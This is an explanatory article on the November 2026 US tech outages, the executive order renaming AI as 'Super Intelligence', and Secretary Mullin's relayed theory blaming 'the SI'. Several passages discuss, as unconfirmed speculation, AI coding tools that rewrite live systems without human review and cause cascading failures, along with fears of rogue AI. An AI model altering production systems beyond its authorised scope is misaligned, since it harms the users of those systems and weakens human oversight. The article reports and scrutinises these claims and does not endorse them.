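# What the Trump administration said about the November 2026 tech outages, and Markwayne Mullin's "SI" remark

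## The outages, the officials and the government's word "SI"

In mid-November 2026, a series of technology failures interrupted Microsoft's email service, American air travel, banking and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the largest US spy agency. On the evening of 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the tech industry, whom he did not name, had a theory that the cause was "the SI". Seven weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House said instead that the failures were side effects of organisations patching and upgrading their computer systems. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the next day in the business magazine Fortune, ran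 under a headline about a White House "starting to admit" that AI was to blame. People have since disputed whether AI caused any of the failures and whether the administration said that it had.

### The failures in order

Microsoft 365, a subscription package of email, document and meeting software, failed first. Accounts differ on the day, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), issued on 20 November, dates the failure to Thursday 12 November. It mainly affected Exchange Online, which stores and delivers customers' email. People could not open their mailboxes or send or receive messages. Microsoft listed fourteen affected services in all, including Teams (chat and meetings), OneDrive (file storage), the AI assistant Copilot and a printing service.

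The length of the outage depends on whether the clean-up is counted. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Office Watch, 2026) reported that email was down for almost 24 hours. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) put the downtime at just under a day for some customers, with organisations around the world affected. According to *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft began investigating on Thursday morning and more than 30 hours later, on Friday evening Eastern time, still could not say when it would finish. By then service had broadly recovered and engineers were monitoring a backlog of delayed messages as it cleared. Office Watch said no email was lost, but advised readers to check that anything important they had sent on the Thursday or Friday had arrived.

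On Friday 13 November, before Microsoft had closed its incident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a nationwide ground stop, an order that bars aircraft from taking off until the agency lifts it. *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that it lasted more than four hours, while CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* gives about five. Radar feeds and communications with aircraft were disrupted at 17 of the FAA's 22 Air Route Traffic Control Centers, which guide aircraft between airports.

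The November order was only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The previous one was in January 2023, when an FAA system that sends notices to pilots malfunctioned. The November stop was also the longest in 25 years, according to the Associated Press report that Newsday ran as *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026).

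The effects outlasted the order because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. On Sunday 15 November, two days after the FAA reopened the airspace, Cartwright still found more than 1,400 cancelled flights within, into or out of the United States, using figures from the tracking company FlightAware. Airlines including American, Delta and JetBlue let passengers change affected trips.

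The problems reached the banks on Monday 16 November, when JPMorgan Chase had trouble for hours with online banking, payments and some customer transactions. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also reported delays, but on transactions that involved Chase, so their reports alone are not evidence that those banks' own systems failed. Lichtenberg cites nearly 5,000 reports about Chase on Downdetector, a website where users log faults. Far more customers than that may have been unable to pay for something.

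Unlike the other outages, the NSA's struck an internal network, so outsiders could not see it. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence explained it on Tuesday 17 November but gave no starting time or duration. It is therefore the hardest of the failures to place in the sequence. Lichtenberg, who left it out, counted five days of failures from Microsoft to Chase. Officials testifying in Congress on 18 November spoke of the past ten days.

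### The officials who spoke

Mullin runs the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA helps defend civilian networks, and Nick Andersen was its acting director. The department therefore had a direct interest in whether an attacker had caused the failures, though it operated none of the systems that had gone down.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the American intelligence agencies, including the NSA. He also leads the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Sean Duffy, the Secretary of Transportation, heads the department that includes the FAA. Marco Rubio, who also commented on the outages, is Secretary of State. Mullin and Clayton appeared before the House Homeland Security Committee on 18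 November with Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI, whose cyber teams had taken part in the investigations.

Because of their posts, Duffy could speak for the FAA and Clayton for the NSA with knowledge from inside the organisation that had failed. Nobody in the cabinet had that kind of knowledge of Microsoft or JPMorgan Chase. On those two failures, officials relied on what the companies and investigators told them or, for Mullin's remark on Fox News, on what a private contact thought.

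### Vulnerabilities, patches and legacy systems

Much of the argument over the outages concerns routine computer maintenance and its terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for instance to read private files or take control of a machine. Most vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes, which may go unnoticed for years and do no harm until somebody finds them. Attackers look for them by scanning, which means running programs that check large numbers of systems for known weaknesses. Clayton told the House committee that malicious actors were using advances in computing to scan more.

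A patch is a change to software that closes a vulnerability or repairs some other fault. The software's maker writes, tests and releases the patch, and every organisation that runs the program then has to install it. Once the patch is released, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the vulnerability, so anyone who has not yet installed it is more exposed than before.

Installing a patch quickly is also risky. Machines often have to restart, and other machines must take over their work while they do. The new code may contain a new mistake or change behaviour that another program relies on. Careful organisations try a patch on a few machines first and keep a way to return to the old version, but the faster patches arrive, the less time they have for either. An upgrade, which replaces a program or piece of equipment with a newer one, carries the same risks on a larger scale.

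The risks grow as systems age. A legacy system is old equipment or software that is still in use, and it is often hard to change safely. The people who built it may have retired, the documentation may be incomplete, and in many cases the owner cannot switch it off for testing because too much depends on it. In November 2026 the FAA still had old copper telecommunications lines, which its contractor L3Harris was replacing with fibre. Most large organisations have both old and new systems. Clayton told the committee members that he could see "different systems from many different decades" in the room, including some that combined several decades in one, and that having old and new equipment on the same network makes upgrading harder.

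### How AI became "SI"

Trump had publicly objected to the word "artificial" more than a year before the outages. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traced the objection to July 2025, when Trump launched his administration's AI Action Plan. "I can't stand it," he said of the name, and he asked for a new one, saying "it's not artificial, it's genius". In December 2025, while signing an order against state AI laws, he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026, he opened a poll on his social network, Truth Social, with options that included "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

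Three days later, on 22 September, Trump settled on "super" instead. He told the United Nations General Assembly that "all United States documents and hopefully the world's" would change to that word. He argued in the same speech, quoted in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026), that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake. A State Department official then told American diplomats to replace the old term throughout their documents and positions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the new term at the UN the next day.

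The formal instruction followed on 29 September in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 2 October. The order makes it administration policy that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the older terms in any applicable setting. The stated reason is that today's systems have outgrown a name from an earlier period.

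According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. It does not alter existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants, or documents that agencies have already issued. It also directs Kratsios to draft legislation that would give SI its own legal definition. The draft was due within 60 days, by 28 November, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks how the order is working out. Agencies got no deadline for adopting the new vocabulary.

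### SI is not superintelligence

Until Congress acts, the order gives SI the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition covers junk mail filters and programs that recommend films, as well as the most capable systems that OpenAI or Anthropic have built. It does not require a machine to match a human being at anything. According to Wiley, the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law.

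Researchers and AI companies had been using a nearly identical word for something much narrower. "Superintelligence", which the industry usually writes as one word without a capital, typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Guy Zidkia, the founder of mylo AI, gave Giella a common definition, describing it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word when he warned that people might not keep control of machines a thousand times more capable than themselves. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

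The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the headline of Giella's own article calls the president's project a "superintelligence rebrand". The difference is important for interpreting officials' remarks about the outages. By the government's definition, a cabinet secretary who blames "the SI" is blaming AI of some kind, which could be a coding assistant or an automated maintenance tool. The term alone is no reason to think he means a machine smarter than its makers, let alone one that has escaped their control. It also doesn't identify which product, or even which type of product, he has in mind.

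Adoption was slow at first, even at the White House. On 2 October its website menu still read "Lead the World in AI", and Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site. On 29 October Inside the Suits found that the menu read "Lead the World in SI". AI.gov had become SI.gov and no longer used the old abbreviation, although one link in the White House menu was still labelled "AI.Gov". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported on 20 October that a State Department cable applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records.

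Giella found that officials had mostly complied by 6 December, but some departments' pages used both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, described it as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. This is weak evidence of defiance, because the order sets no deadline for agencies to switch and the pages may just be late.

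The order has no force outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded with an order that keeps state agencies using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for an advanced language model at or near the level of true superintelligence, which would give the abbreviation yet another meaning. Several technology executives adopted the new term. Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used "SI" on a call with investors.

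Trump has called people "the enemy" if they keep saying "artificial intelligence". His cabinet has followed his lead. On 13 November, while flights were still grounded across the country, Mullin corrected a reporter who had said "AI".

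## What Mullin said on Fox News, and whose words they were

During a short briefing on the White House lawn, a reporter told Mullin that people thought the failure might be "an AI related error or issue". Mullin corrected the term, saying "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," and then answered, "you just cannot rule out anything at this point." Hendrix, who quoted the exchange, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking about the name. The answer was Mullin's own, and it committed him to very little. Nobody had yet established the cause of the ground stop, and "anything" covered a cyberattack or a broken cable as well as AI.

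Three days later, on Fox News, he had much more to say about AI, but most of it came from somebody else.

### The interview in order

Mullin spoke to Sean Hannity, who hosts an evening talk show on Fox News. The clip the network posted, *Mullin urges Americans to 'breathe' amid tech disruptions* (2026), runs six minutes and 35 seconds. Neither its title nor its description mentions AI, so Fox's editors apparently considered his reassurance the main news.

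Mullin described two conversations, the first with CISA, his department's cyber defence agency. *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark*, a Newsweek article (Backus, 2026), reports that Mullin had asked CISA whether the outages were connected to a cyberattack. CISA replied that it saw no sign of an attack and no apparent connection between the failures. In Backus's account, the agency offered no view on what had caused them.

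Hannity asked whether observers were justified in being "suspicious" of AI after the ground stop and the other failures, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, published by the technology site Futurism. Mullin said he had talked to "one guy in the tech industry" who did not want to be named. "It's not Elon," he added, meaning Elon Musk. Mullin had asked this contact "what could be causing these outages?" and described the reply this way: "He said I believe it's the SI". The contact's reason was that existing programs "aren't designed to work as fast as SI is".

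Mullin then compared programs that write and repair code to building work on a house. He ended by saying, "That was the conversation I had today. That kind of makes sense to me" (Neal, 2026, *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*, Daily Beast).

### "He said"

Mullin was quoting his contact when he said "I believe it's the SI". He had just repeated the question he put to the contact, and he introduced the answer with "He said", so the "I" is the contact. Reporters heard the sentence slightly differently. Tangermann has "it's the SI", Neal has "it's SI" and Backus has "that it's the SI", but in all three versions Mullin is quoting another man. Mullin also attributed the theory to someone else on the business channel CNBC the next day, introducing it as "the way it was described to me", as Rosciglione (2026) reported for the Daily Beast in *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate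 of Major Outages*.

It is harder to tell where the contact's words end. Mullin does not repeat "he said" for the part about self-repairing code and the house, so it may be the contact's explanation or Mullin's illustration of it. Backus attributes the worry about self-correcting programs to the expert and the comparison with a house to Mullin. Lichtenberg, in Fortune, treats the house as Mullin's own description. Mullin's closing remark about "the conversation I had today" suggests that he meant to report all of it as something he had heard, though probably not word for word.

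Even the term "SI" may have been Mullin's. Neal found it curious that someone in the industry would use it, since it had largely failed to catch on outside the administration. A few technology executives had adopted it by then, so the contact may have said "SI". But Mullin had changed a reporter's "AI" to "SI" on the White House lawn three days earlier, and he could easily have done the same to his contact's words.

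Mullin gave his own opinion in the last sentence, saying that the theory "kind of makes sense to me". This was a weak endorsement, but it went beyond passing a message along, and he chose to give the theory on national television in answer to a question about AI. He did not say in any of the quoted passages that CISA, the FBI or anyone else investigating the failures agreed with it.

### How the press attributed the sentence

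Backus was the most careful, and introduced the quotation as something the expert had told Mullin. Newsweek's earlier article, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* by Edwards, was less careful. Its headline attributes the idea to the whole department, and its opening sentence attributes it to Mullin. The expert appears in the next paragraph, but Edwards then introduces the long quotation with "He said", so the expert's reasoning reads as Mullin's own statement to Hannity.

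Other outlets made the contact's role clear but overstated what Mullin believed. Tangermann quoted the exchange with "He said" intact but wrote that Mullin had "strongly suggested" that AI was to blame. Neal mocked the thin sourcing in his headline and first sentence, but that sentence also said Mullin thought a "rogue" AI platform could be responsible. The word "rogue" does not appear in any of Neal's quotes from Mullin.

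Lichtenberg's version had the most serious error. He told readers that Mullin's source was a tech-industry contact, but in the next sentence he attributed the words "I believe that it's the SI" to Mullin. A reader would conclude that both men had said they believed it. Fortune's short description of the article for search engines and social media leaves out the contact. According to that description, Mullin "told Fox News that super intelligence was behind the wave of failures", which is stronger than what either man had said, since the contact only believed it and Mullin thought it made some sense.

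The contact is also missing from the summaries and headlines that several smaller sites used. Bolt (2026) wrote in *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack*, for the conservative site Townhall, that Mullin said problems with integrating AI were the likely cause. Margolis (2026), in *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling*, for PJ Media, also conservative, attributed the theory to Mullin. Vasile (2026) wrote in *Mullin*, a short item for the aviation site AirlineGeeks, that Mullin said AI could be playing a role. Since two of these three sites are conservative, hostility to the administration probably doesn't explain the omission. The sites may have left the contact out because a shorter sentence is easier to fit into a headline.

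Mullin, a cabinet secretary, was repeating a guess by one unnamed contact and said that he found it plausible. Without that attribution, the head of the department that includes CISA appears to be announcing what he believes caused the outages, and readers would naturally assume that his belief rests on what investigators had found. On CNBC, he repeated the contact's theory after complaining about experts who present their suspicions as truth when "none of them are in the room". But he gave no sign that his contact had taken part in an investigation or seen any records from the failed systems.

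Outsiders also can't judge how much the contact knows. Mullin told CNBC that the theory came from "a leading tech industry, actually the owner", presumably meaning the owner of a leading technology company. Such a person might know a great deal about large computer systems, but might also have products to sell or competitors to blame.

### What the theory says

In the version Mullin gave Hannity, a company first installs a program that can write code. The program then "self-fixes itself", which presumably means that it finds faults and rewrites code without waiting for a person. Each repair has effects elsewhere, which Mullin compared to change orders on a house. A change order is an amendment to the agreed work after a project has begun. An owner who asks the builder to move a kitchen wall may find that the wiring, the pipes and the floor above have to change too. Mullin called this a "ripple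 effect". Finally, the changes overrun systems that weren't built to work at the speed of AI.

Software can behave like the house. Suppose an automated tool makes a small repair to the way one of a bank's programs records dates. The repair may be fine by itself, but another program still requires the old format and rejects every record it receives. The first program keeps resending the rejected records until the machine that handles them has no capacity left for customers.

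Mullin did not explain how the ripple effect leads to the overload, and his description could fit several technical problems. One possibility is that AI was editing systems while customers were using them. A company might let an AI coding tool install its own repairs with little or no human review. If one of those repairs caused an outage, the company's records should show an automated change shortly before the failure, and undoing the change should help.

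AI could also have added load without changing any code. Programs that act on a user's behalf can send requests much faster than a person can click, and an old system designed for human customers may not be able to handle them. In that case, engineers would expect to find a jump in traffic rather than a bad repair.

A more indirect possibility is that people were changing old systems too quickly, partly because of AI. Programmers can write code faster with AI, and security teams can use it to find more vulnerabilities, so more patches arrive and the organisation's staff have less time to test them before installing them. This could happen even if no AI program had touched the system that failed.

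Mullin's words on Fox best fit the idea of AI editing live systems. He described a program that writes code, "goes in" and repairs itself, and his house comparison is about alterations. Extra traffic would explain his talk of overrun systems, but not the self-repair. Hurried patching by human staff would explain the ripple effect and the trouble with old equipment, but not the self-repair either. Edwards's paraphrase, in which fast-moving AI overwhelms older systems that cannot keep pace, leaves out the self-repair and so makes the theory sound more like a capacity problem.

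Mullin himself moved in that direction the next day. In the passage that Rosciglione quotes from CNBC, he left out both the self-repairing code and the house. He said his contact had "basically said" that today's computers and the programs on them could not keep up, whereas computers used to be "more powerful than the technology". This describes machines that are too weak for their software, which fits extra load better than automated repairs. Either the contact had made both points or Mullin was not sure which one he was repeating. Because the two versions differ so much, it would be unwise to treat the exact wording of either as the contact's considered view.

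None of these possibilities requires superintelligence in the researchers' sense, although Backus explained "SI" in square brackets as "superintelligence", written as one word. The ripple effect does not require AI, because a human programmer's repair can spread the same way. Lichtenberg similarly wrote that Mullin's description sounded more like the companies' own explanations than like a rogue superintelligence.

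### Which outages it was meant to explain

Mullin asked the contact about "these outages", and the quoted parts of the interview don't show which ones he meant. Neal took him to mean the failures at the banks and United Airlines on Monday 16 November. United had delayed flights that day for more than 90 minutes after pilots reported trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's weight before take-off. Edwards and Tangermann applied the theory to the whole series of outages, including the ground stop.

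Mullin also told Hannity that the incidents were "all individually unrelated". The theory seems to explain several of them at once, but the two claims can both be true, because companies that each let AI alter their systems could suffer separate failures for the same kind of reason. Mullin didn't make that argument or otherwise explain how the theory fitted with what CISA had told him.

On CNBC on Tuesday, Mullin limited the theory to private companies, excluding the FAA. He wanted "to be very clear" that the agency's failure came from work on 50-year-old equipment with copper wire that should have been fibre, and he called it a "completely separate issue" from what had happened at the companies. Later reports that still applied the theory to the ground stop were relying on his Monday version.

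### "98 percent certainty"

People also remembered Mullin telling Hannity that he could say "with 98 percent certainty we're not seeing a cyberattack". The 98 percent figure was about cyberattacks and had nothing to do with AI.

*Stephen Miller Pulls Markwayne Mullin From TV After Fox News Interview* (2026), from the gossip site RadarOnline, wrongly says that Mullin was reportedly 98% sure the disruptions were related to AI. Mullin was 98% sure that there had been no cyberattack, and he gave no odds for the AI theory. An accident with an AI tool is not a cyberattack, so he could be that sure and still have no idea whether AI was involved. The remaining 2% was the chance he left for an attack, not his estimate for AI.

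He used the figure again on Tuesday 17 November. According to Rosciglione, this was in the CNBC interview, where the anchor Becky Quick objected that officials had said only that they saw no signs of an attack, not that there had been none. She added that Iran, which was at war with the United States, would have good reason to keep quiet about one. Mullin started to say "90", broke off to say that "nothing's 100 percent", and settled on 98. Tangermann (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*, writes that Mullin said the same words to reporters outside the White House that day. Either he repeated himself exactly or the two accounts describe the same occasion.

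Mullin didn't explain how he got the figure, and his hesitation over "90" suggests that he hadn't calculated it. It is best understood as a way of saying "almost certainly not". In support, he said that the government had "the experts in the room" and that it would have been glad to find a culprit because it could then have hit back. The second reason is some evidence that officials weren't hiding an attack they knew about, but it doesn't answer Quick's objection that they might have missed one.

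### What Mullin and his department said afterwards

The Daily Beast asked the department for comment on the interview, and Newsweek contacted Mullin's office on Tuesday night. Neither article includes a reply, though Newsweek published within hours of asking.

On Wednesday 18 November, Mullin testified to the House Homeland Security Committee that the outages were unrelated and that cyberattacks had not caused them, according to the Associated Press report that KSL published as *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. He had told Hannity the same thing, but had also mentioned the contact. The security officials at the hearing tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*. According to Matishak, Mullin also said that the administration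 would ask companies to share more information about big patches before installing them. He had suggested something similar on CNBC, where he said companies should warn their customers about scheduled upgrades and the disruption they might cause.

By then other officials were speaking about the outages in his place. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), released on the day of the hearing, names Clayton and Rubio in its title but not Mullin. The next day, *Stephen Miller Puts Markwayne Mullin in TV 'Timeout'* (Leeman, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Miller, the White House chief of staff, had taken Mullin off television and assigned Clayton and Rubio to respond. Politico relied on two unnamed people, who said officials were frustrated with Mullin's messages on the outages and with an interview about immigration.

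Leeman's article quotes Taylor Rogers, a White House spokesperson, as saying there was "no indication of malicious foreign cyberattacks or SI-related attacks", and reports a similar statement from a spokesperson for Mullin's department. Rogers's statement doesn't contradict what Mullin had said on Fox, though it sounds like a rejection of it. Mullin's contact had described programs that accidentally damaged other systems while doing the work companies had installed them to do, and had not alleged an attack.

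## The White House account: separate failures caused by patches and upgrades

The White House release, issued on the morning of the House hearing on 18 November, consists mostly of things Clayton and Rubio had told interviewers and reporters the day before. Between them, they said that there had been no cyberattack, that the incidents were unrelated, that they happened because organisations were patching and upgrading, and that America was leading the effort to harden its digital infrastructure, or make it more difficult to attack.

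The president had been less reassuring. When reporters in Manila asked Trump on Tuesday whether the Chase outage concerned him, he replied "It's life" and "It's fine", according to ABC News' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026), an Associated Press report. Rubio, who was travelling with him, took the public's worry more seriously and said the best way to deal with it was to tell people openly what the government knew. Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, had asked the White House for the same openness on Fox News earlier that day. She later praised the White House for having Clayton explain the outages on Fox Business.

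### No sign of an attack

According to the release, the administration saw no indication of a coordinated cyberattack, state-sponsored activity or a "malign actor". The last term is the broadest, because it covers a criminal gang or a lone hacker as well as a foreign government. Rubio listed most of these possibilities and said there was "zero evidence" for any of them.

Officials differed in how certain they sounded. The phrase "no indication" does not rule out Becky Quick's objection that investigators might have missed an attack. Clayton did rule one out on CNBC, saying, "This is not a cyberattack". ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that he was only "fairly confident" on Fox Business the same day.

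Clayton's main argument was that officials had looked for signs of an attack and found none. He thought they could trust this result because, as he put it, "we know those things exist", and they had looked for them before. He seems to have meant that intruders leave traces, such as a program that nobody in the organisation installed, and that agencies with long experience of foreign hackers know which traces to look for. He named no particular sign in these interviews. His argument is also weaker if an attacker used a new method, which might leave no familiar traces.

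Rubio argued instead that each event "has an explanation or a cause" that involves no hostile actor. This argument is stronger because it does not rely on an absence of evidence. If engineers can trace a failure to a change, and service returns once they deal with it, they have little reason to suspect a hacker as well. All four organisations had given some kind of cause by then. According to ABC News, Microsoft traced its failure to "an earlier network capacity upgrade" and the FAA blamed an upgrade to its routers, the devices that direct data through a network. JPMorgan Chase cited "a software bug" that was "not cyber-related", and the NSA cited "routine maintenance".

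An organisation may find it easier to admit to an accident than to a break-in, so these explanations are not fully independent evidence. But Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also said on Tuesday there was no indication of a cyberattack, foreign interference or "some coordinated effort". Warner is a Democrat whose party had just won control of Congress, so he had no obvious political reason to cover for the administration.

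### Separate incidents

Rubio told reporters that the failures were "different in their causation". He said Microsoft's failure had nothing to do with the FAA's, and the FAA's had nothing to do with the banks'.

The causes the organisations gave support him. The FAA cited new routers and JPMorgan Chase cited a bug, and none of the explanations involves a shared supplier or a fault that spread from one of the four organisations to another. Delays did spread from Chase to other banks, but officials treated the banking trouble as one incident.

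Clayton attributed the separate failures to a rush to patch and upgrade, and this common background is one reason people have disputed the word "unrelated". Mullin told the House committee that investigators had "seen nothing that would indicate that they are related". He also said he had "absolutely not" seen outages come so close together before, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026).

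### How a patch becomes an outage

Clayton said officials held their explanation "with confidence". In that explanation, a failure begins when somebody finds a vulnerability, which he said was now easier to do because SI could scan systems more quickly. The institution that runs the vulnerable software takes the system down to install a patch, and when staff bring it back up, it may not behave as they expected.

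The trouble can then spread, because large systems pass work to one another. Clayton said that in some cases these "handoffs" were failing too. Suppose a bank patches the computer that checks customers' passwords, and it comes back slower than before. The payment system waits a few seconds for a response, times out and sends the request again. Soon the password computer receives several requests for every customer and slows down further. Customers cannot pay, even though the patch closed the vulnerability and nobody touched the payment system.

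More patching could also cause more outages even if nobody became more careless. If one patch in a thousand causes an outage that the public notices, an organisation that installs 100 patches a month will have one about every ten months, and an organisation that installs 500 will have one about every two months. Clayton said that institutions were patching "on much larger scale", but the quotations that the White House chose include no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the increase was large enough to explain four major failures in less than a week.

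The explanation fits some of the outages better than others, and it fits the NSA's most clearly. The agency's internal network, which employees use to share classified information, went down on Tuesday 17 November during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance". *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Clayton attributed system outages, including the NSA's, to security patches that followed the discovery of a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

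Microsoft and the FAA had been making upgrades, but a capacity upgrade and new routers are not patches for a vulnerability. Chase's "software bug" could have come from a patch, an upgrade or neither. Clayton's account covers most of this because he mentioned upgrades as well as patches. But because the account is so broad, the public learns less from it about any single outage. Organisations change their systems all the time, so almost any failure will follow a change of some kind.

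### "A good news story"

Clayton called the wave of patching "a good news story" because "everybody recognizes it's time to upgrade their systems". A bad patch usually interrupts service for some hours, and the owner's engineers can repair it, whereas a successful attack may do lasting damage. On this view, the public noticed the outages that patching caused but could not see the attacks it prevented.

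Rubio also saw good news in the companies' behaviour. He said they were "immediately sharing vulnerabilities" because they did not want anyone to accuse them of a cover-up. If he was right, organisations that use the same software would learn of a vulnerability sooner, but would all have to patch it at about the same time.

This is a good argument for patching, but it does not excuse every outage that patching causes. Organisations install most patches without the public noticing, so when one stops people from paying bills, something has usually gone wrong in the testing or the plan for returning to the old version. Warner described much the same situation as Clayton, but less optimistically. He said that AI was finding vulnerabilities at "unprecedented speed" and that companies and agencies were under "enormous pressure" to patch them, "often all at once". In his view, this strained "systems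 that weren't built to handle that pace of change".

The claim that America was leading rests on a single remark by Clayton, who said that everyone needed to work together to patch and report vulnerabilities and added that "it is where the U.S. is leading". He did not say which countries were behind or how he had compared them. At the hearing the next day, he predicted that the United States would come out of its upgrades "stronger than any country in the world", which nobody can check yet.

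"Hardening" is also too strong a word for some of the work that went wrong. The NSA was closing a vulnerability, but the FAA's outage happened while a contractor was replacing old copper wire at a radio facility in Arkansas, and Microsoft had added capacity to its network. Both changes may have been overdue, but neither description suggests that the purpose was to keep attackers out.

### What officials told Congress

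Clayton repeated the account under oath at the hearing on 18 November. He said that the timing of the outages "can raise questions, and it should", but that "based on what we know today" they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He had not qualified the account in this way on CNBC.

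Clayton also told the committee that patching had sped up because of "advancements in compute and in applications". Since attackers were using these advances to scan for vulnerabilities, he wanted defenders to use them too. He said a number of large financial institutions already did. Matishak thought Clayton went further than the other two witnesses in explaining why so many systems had failed.

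Raia said there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious cyber activity in any of the incidents. His statement is more useful evidence than a cabinet secretary's general assurance because the FBI's cyber teams had worked on the investigations "from day one". Investigators still had work to do, and Raia said the bureau would keep working with Homeland Security and Clayton's office to be "120 percent sure".

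Mullin again said he was 98 percent confident, this time that the outages had "nothing to do with our adversaries" hacking American systems. He used part of his opening statement to defend the response to the ground stop. He said "the whole of government went to work," including every cabinet member with any responsibility for the problem. He called it "a great success" that controllers had landed more than 4,000 aircraft without an incident. That is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't explain why the system failed.

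Mullin made the hearing's one practical proposal, that companies give notice of large changes. The administration would hold a call with them about it. He presented the idea as voluntary, saying, "We're not pressuring the industry to do it." His reason was that unexplained outages caused "a tremendous amount of fear" online.

Warnings would probably reduce the fear. A customer who knows that a bank is upgrading its systems overnight is less likely to suspect Iran when the app stops working in the morning. Warnings would do little to prevent the outages, though, and they would be less useful when a change causes trouble only later. Microsoft blamed an "earlier" upgrade, so customers warned about it might have forgotten by the time their email failed. Companies might also hesitate to announce an urgent security patch in advance, since attackers would then know there was a vulnerability to look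 for.

*Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said organisations should build systems that can withstand disruption, whether it comes from "a bad patch", a failed modernisation or an attack. He was speaking on 17 November at FedTalks, a technology conference. He thought the cause mattered less than the result, because people "just care about the outcomes", such as clean water and food in the shops. He worried that talk of a "vulnpocalypse", a nickname for the many vulnerabilities that AI has found, had led people to forget about building and testing for resilience.

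This adds usefully to Clayton's account, because a bad patch explains why one system stopped working but not why the failure grounded aircraft across the country. A resilient network would have had another route for the data or a quick way to undo the change. Andersen told a reporter after the speech that CISA had found nothing to suggest malicious activity in the FAA's case. When asked about the NSA, he referred the question to the Defense Department.

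### More outages to come

Clayton soon went from explaining the outages to predicting more. On Sunday 22 November, he told the CNN host Dana Bash that there would be "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service", and added, "That is going to happen." *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) treated this as alarming, while *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (Camp, 2026) described the same interview as "some reassurance". Both descriptions are reasonable, since Clayton said the failures would continue but were not attacks.

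Accounts of the interview differ on why Clayton expected more trouble. The Jerusalem Post's *Chief of US intelligence, Jay Clayton, predicts more tech outages* says that companies and government agencies were replacing ageing systems. Parks (2026), in *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*, attributes the expected trouble to updates to AI models and computing. Betz (2026), in *US intel chief warns of 'bumps in the road' amid tech upgrades*, combines the two, reporting that companies were modernising legacy systems for AI and that more disruption was likely in banking and aviation.

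All three emphasised modernisation, while Clayton's account the week before had started with vulnerabilities. The difference matters for how long the disruption might last, because organisations can work through a backlog of urgent patches in weeks or months, but replacing equipment accumulated over several decades takes years.

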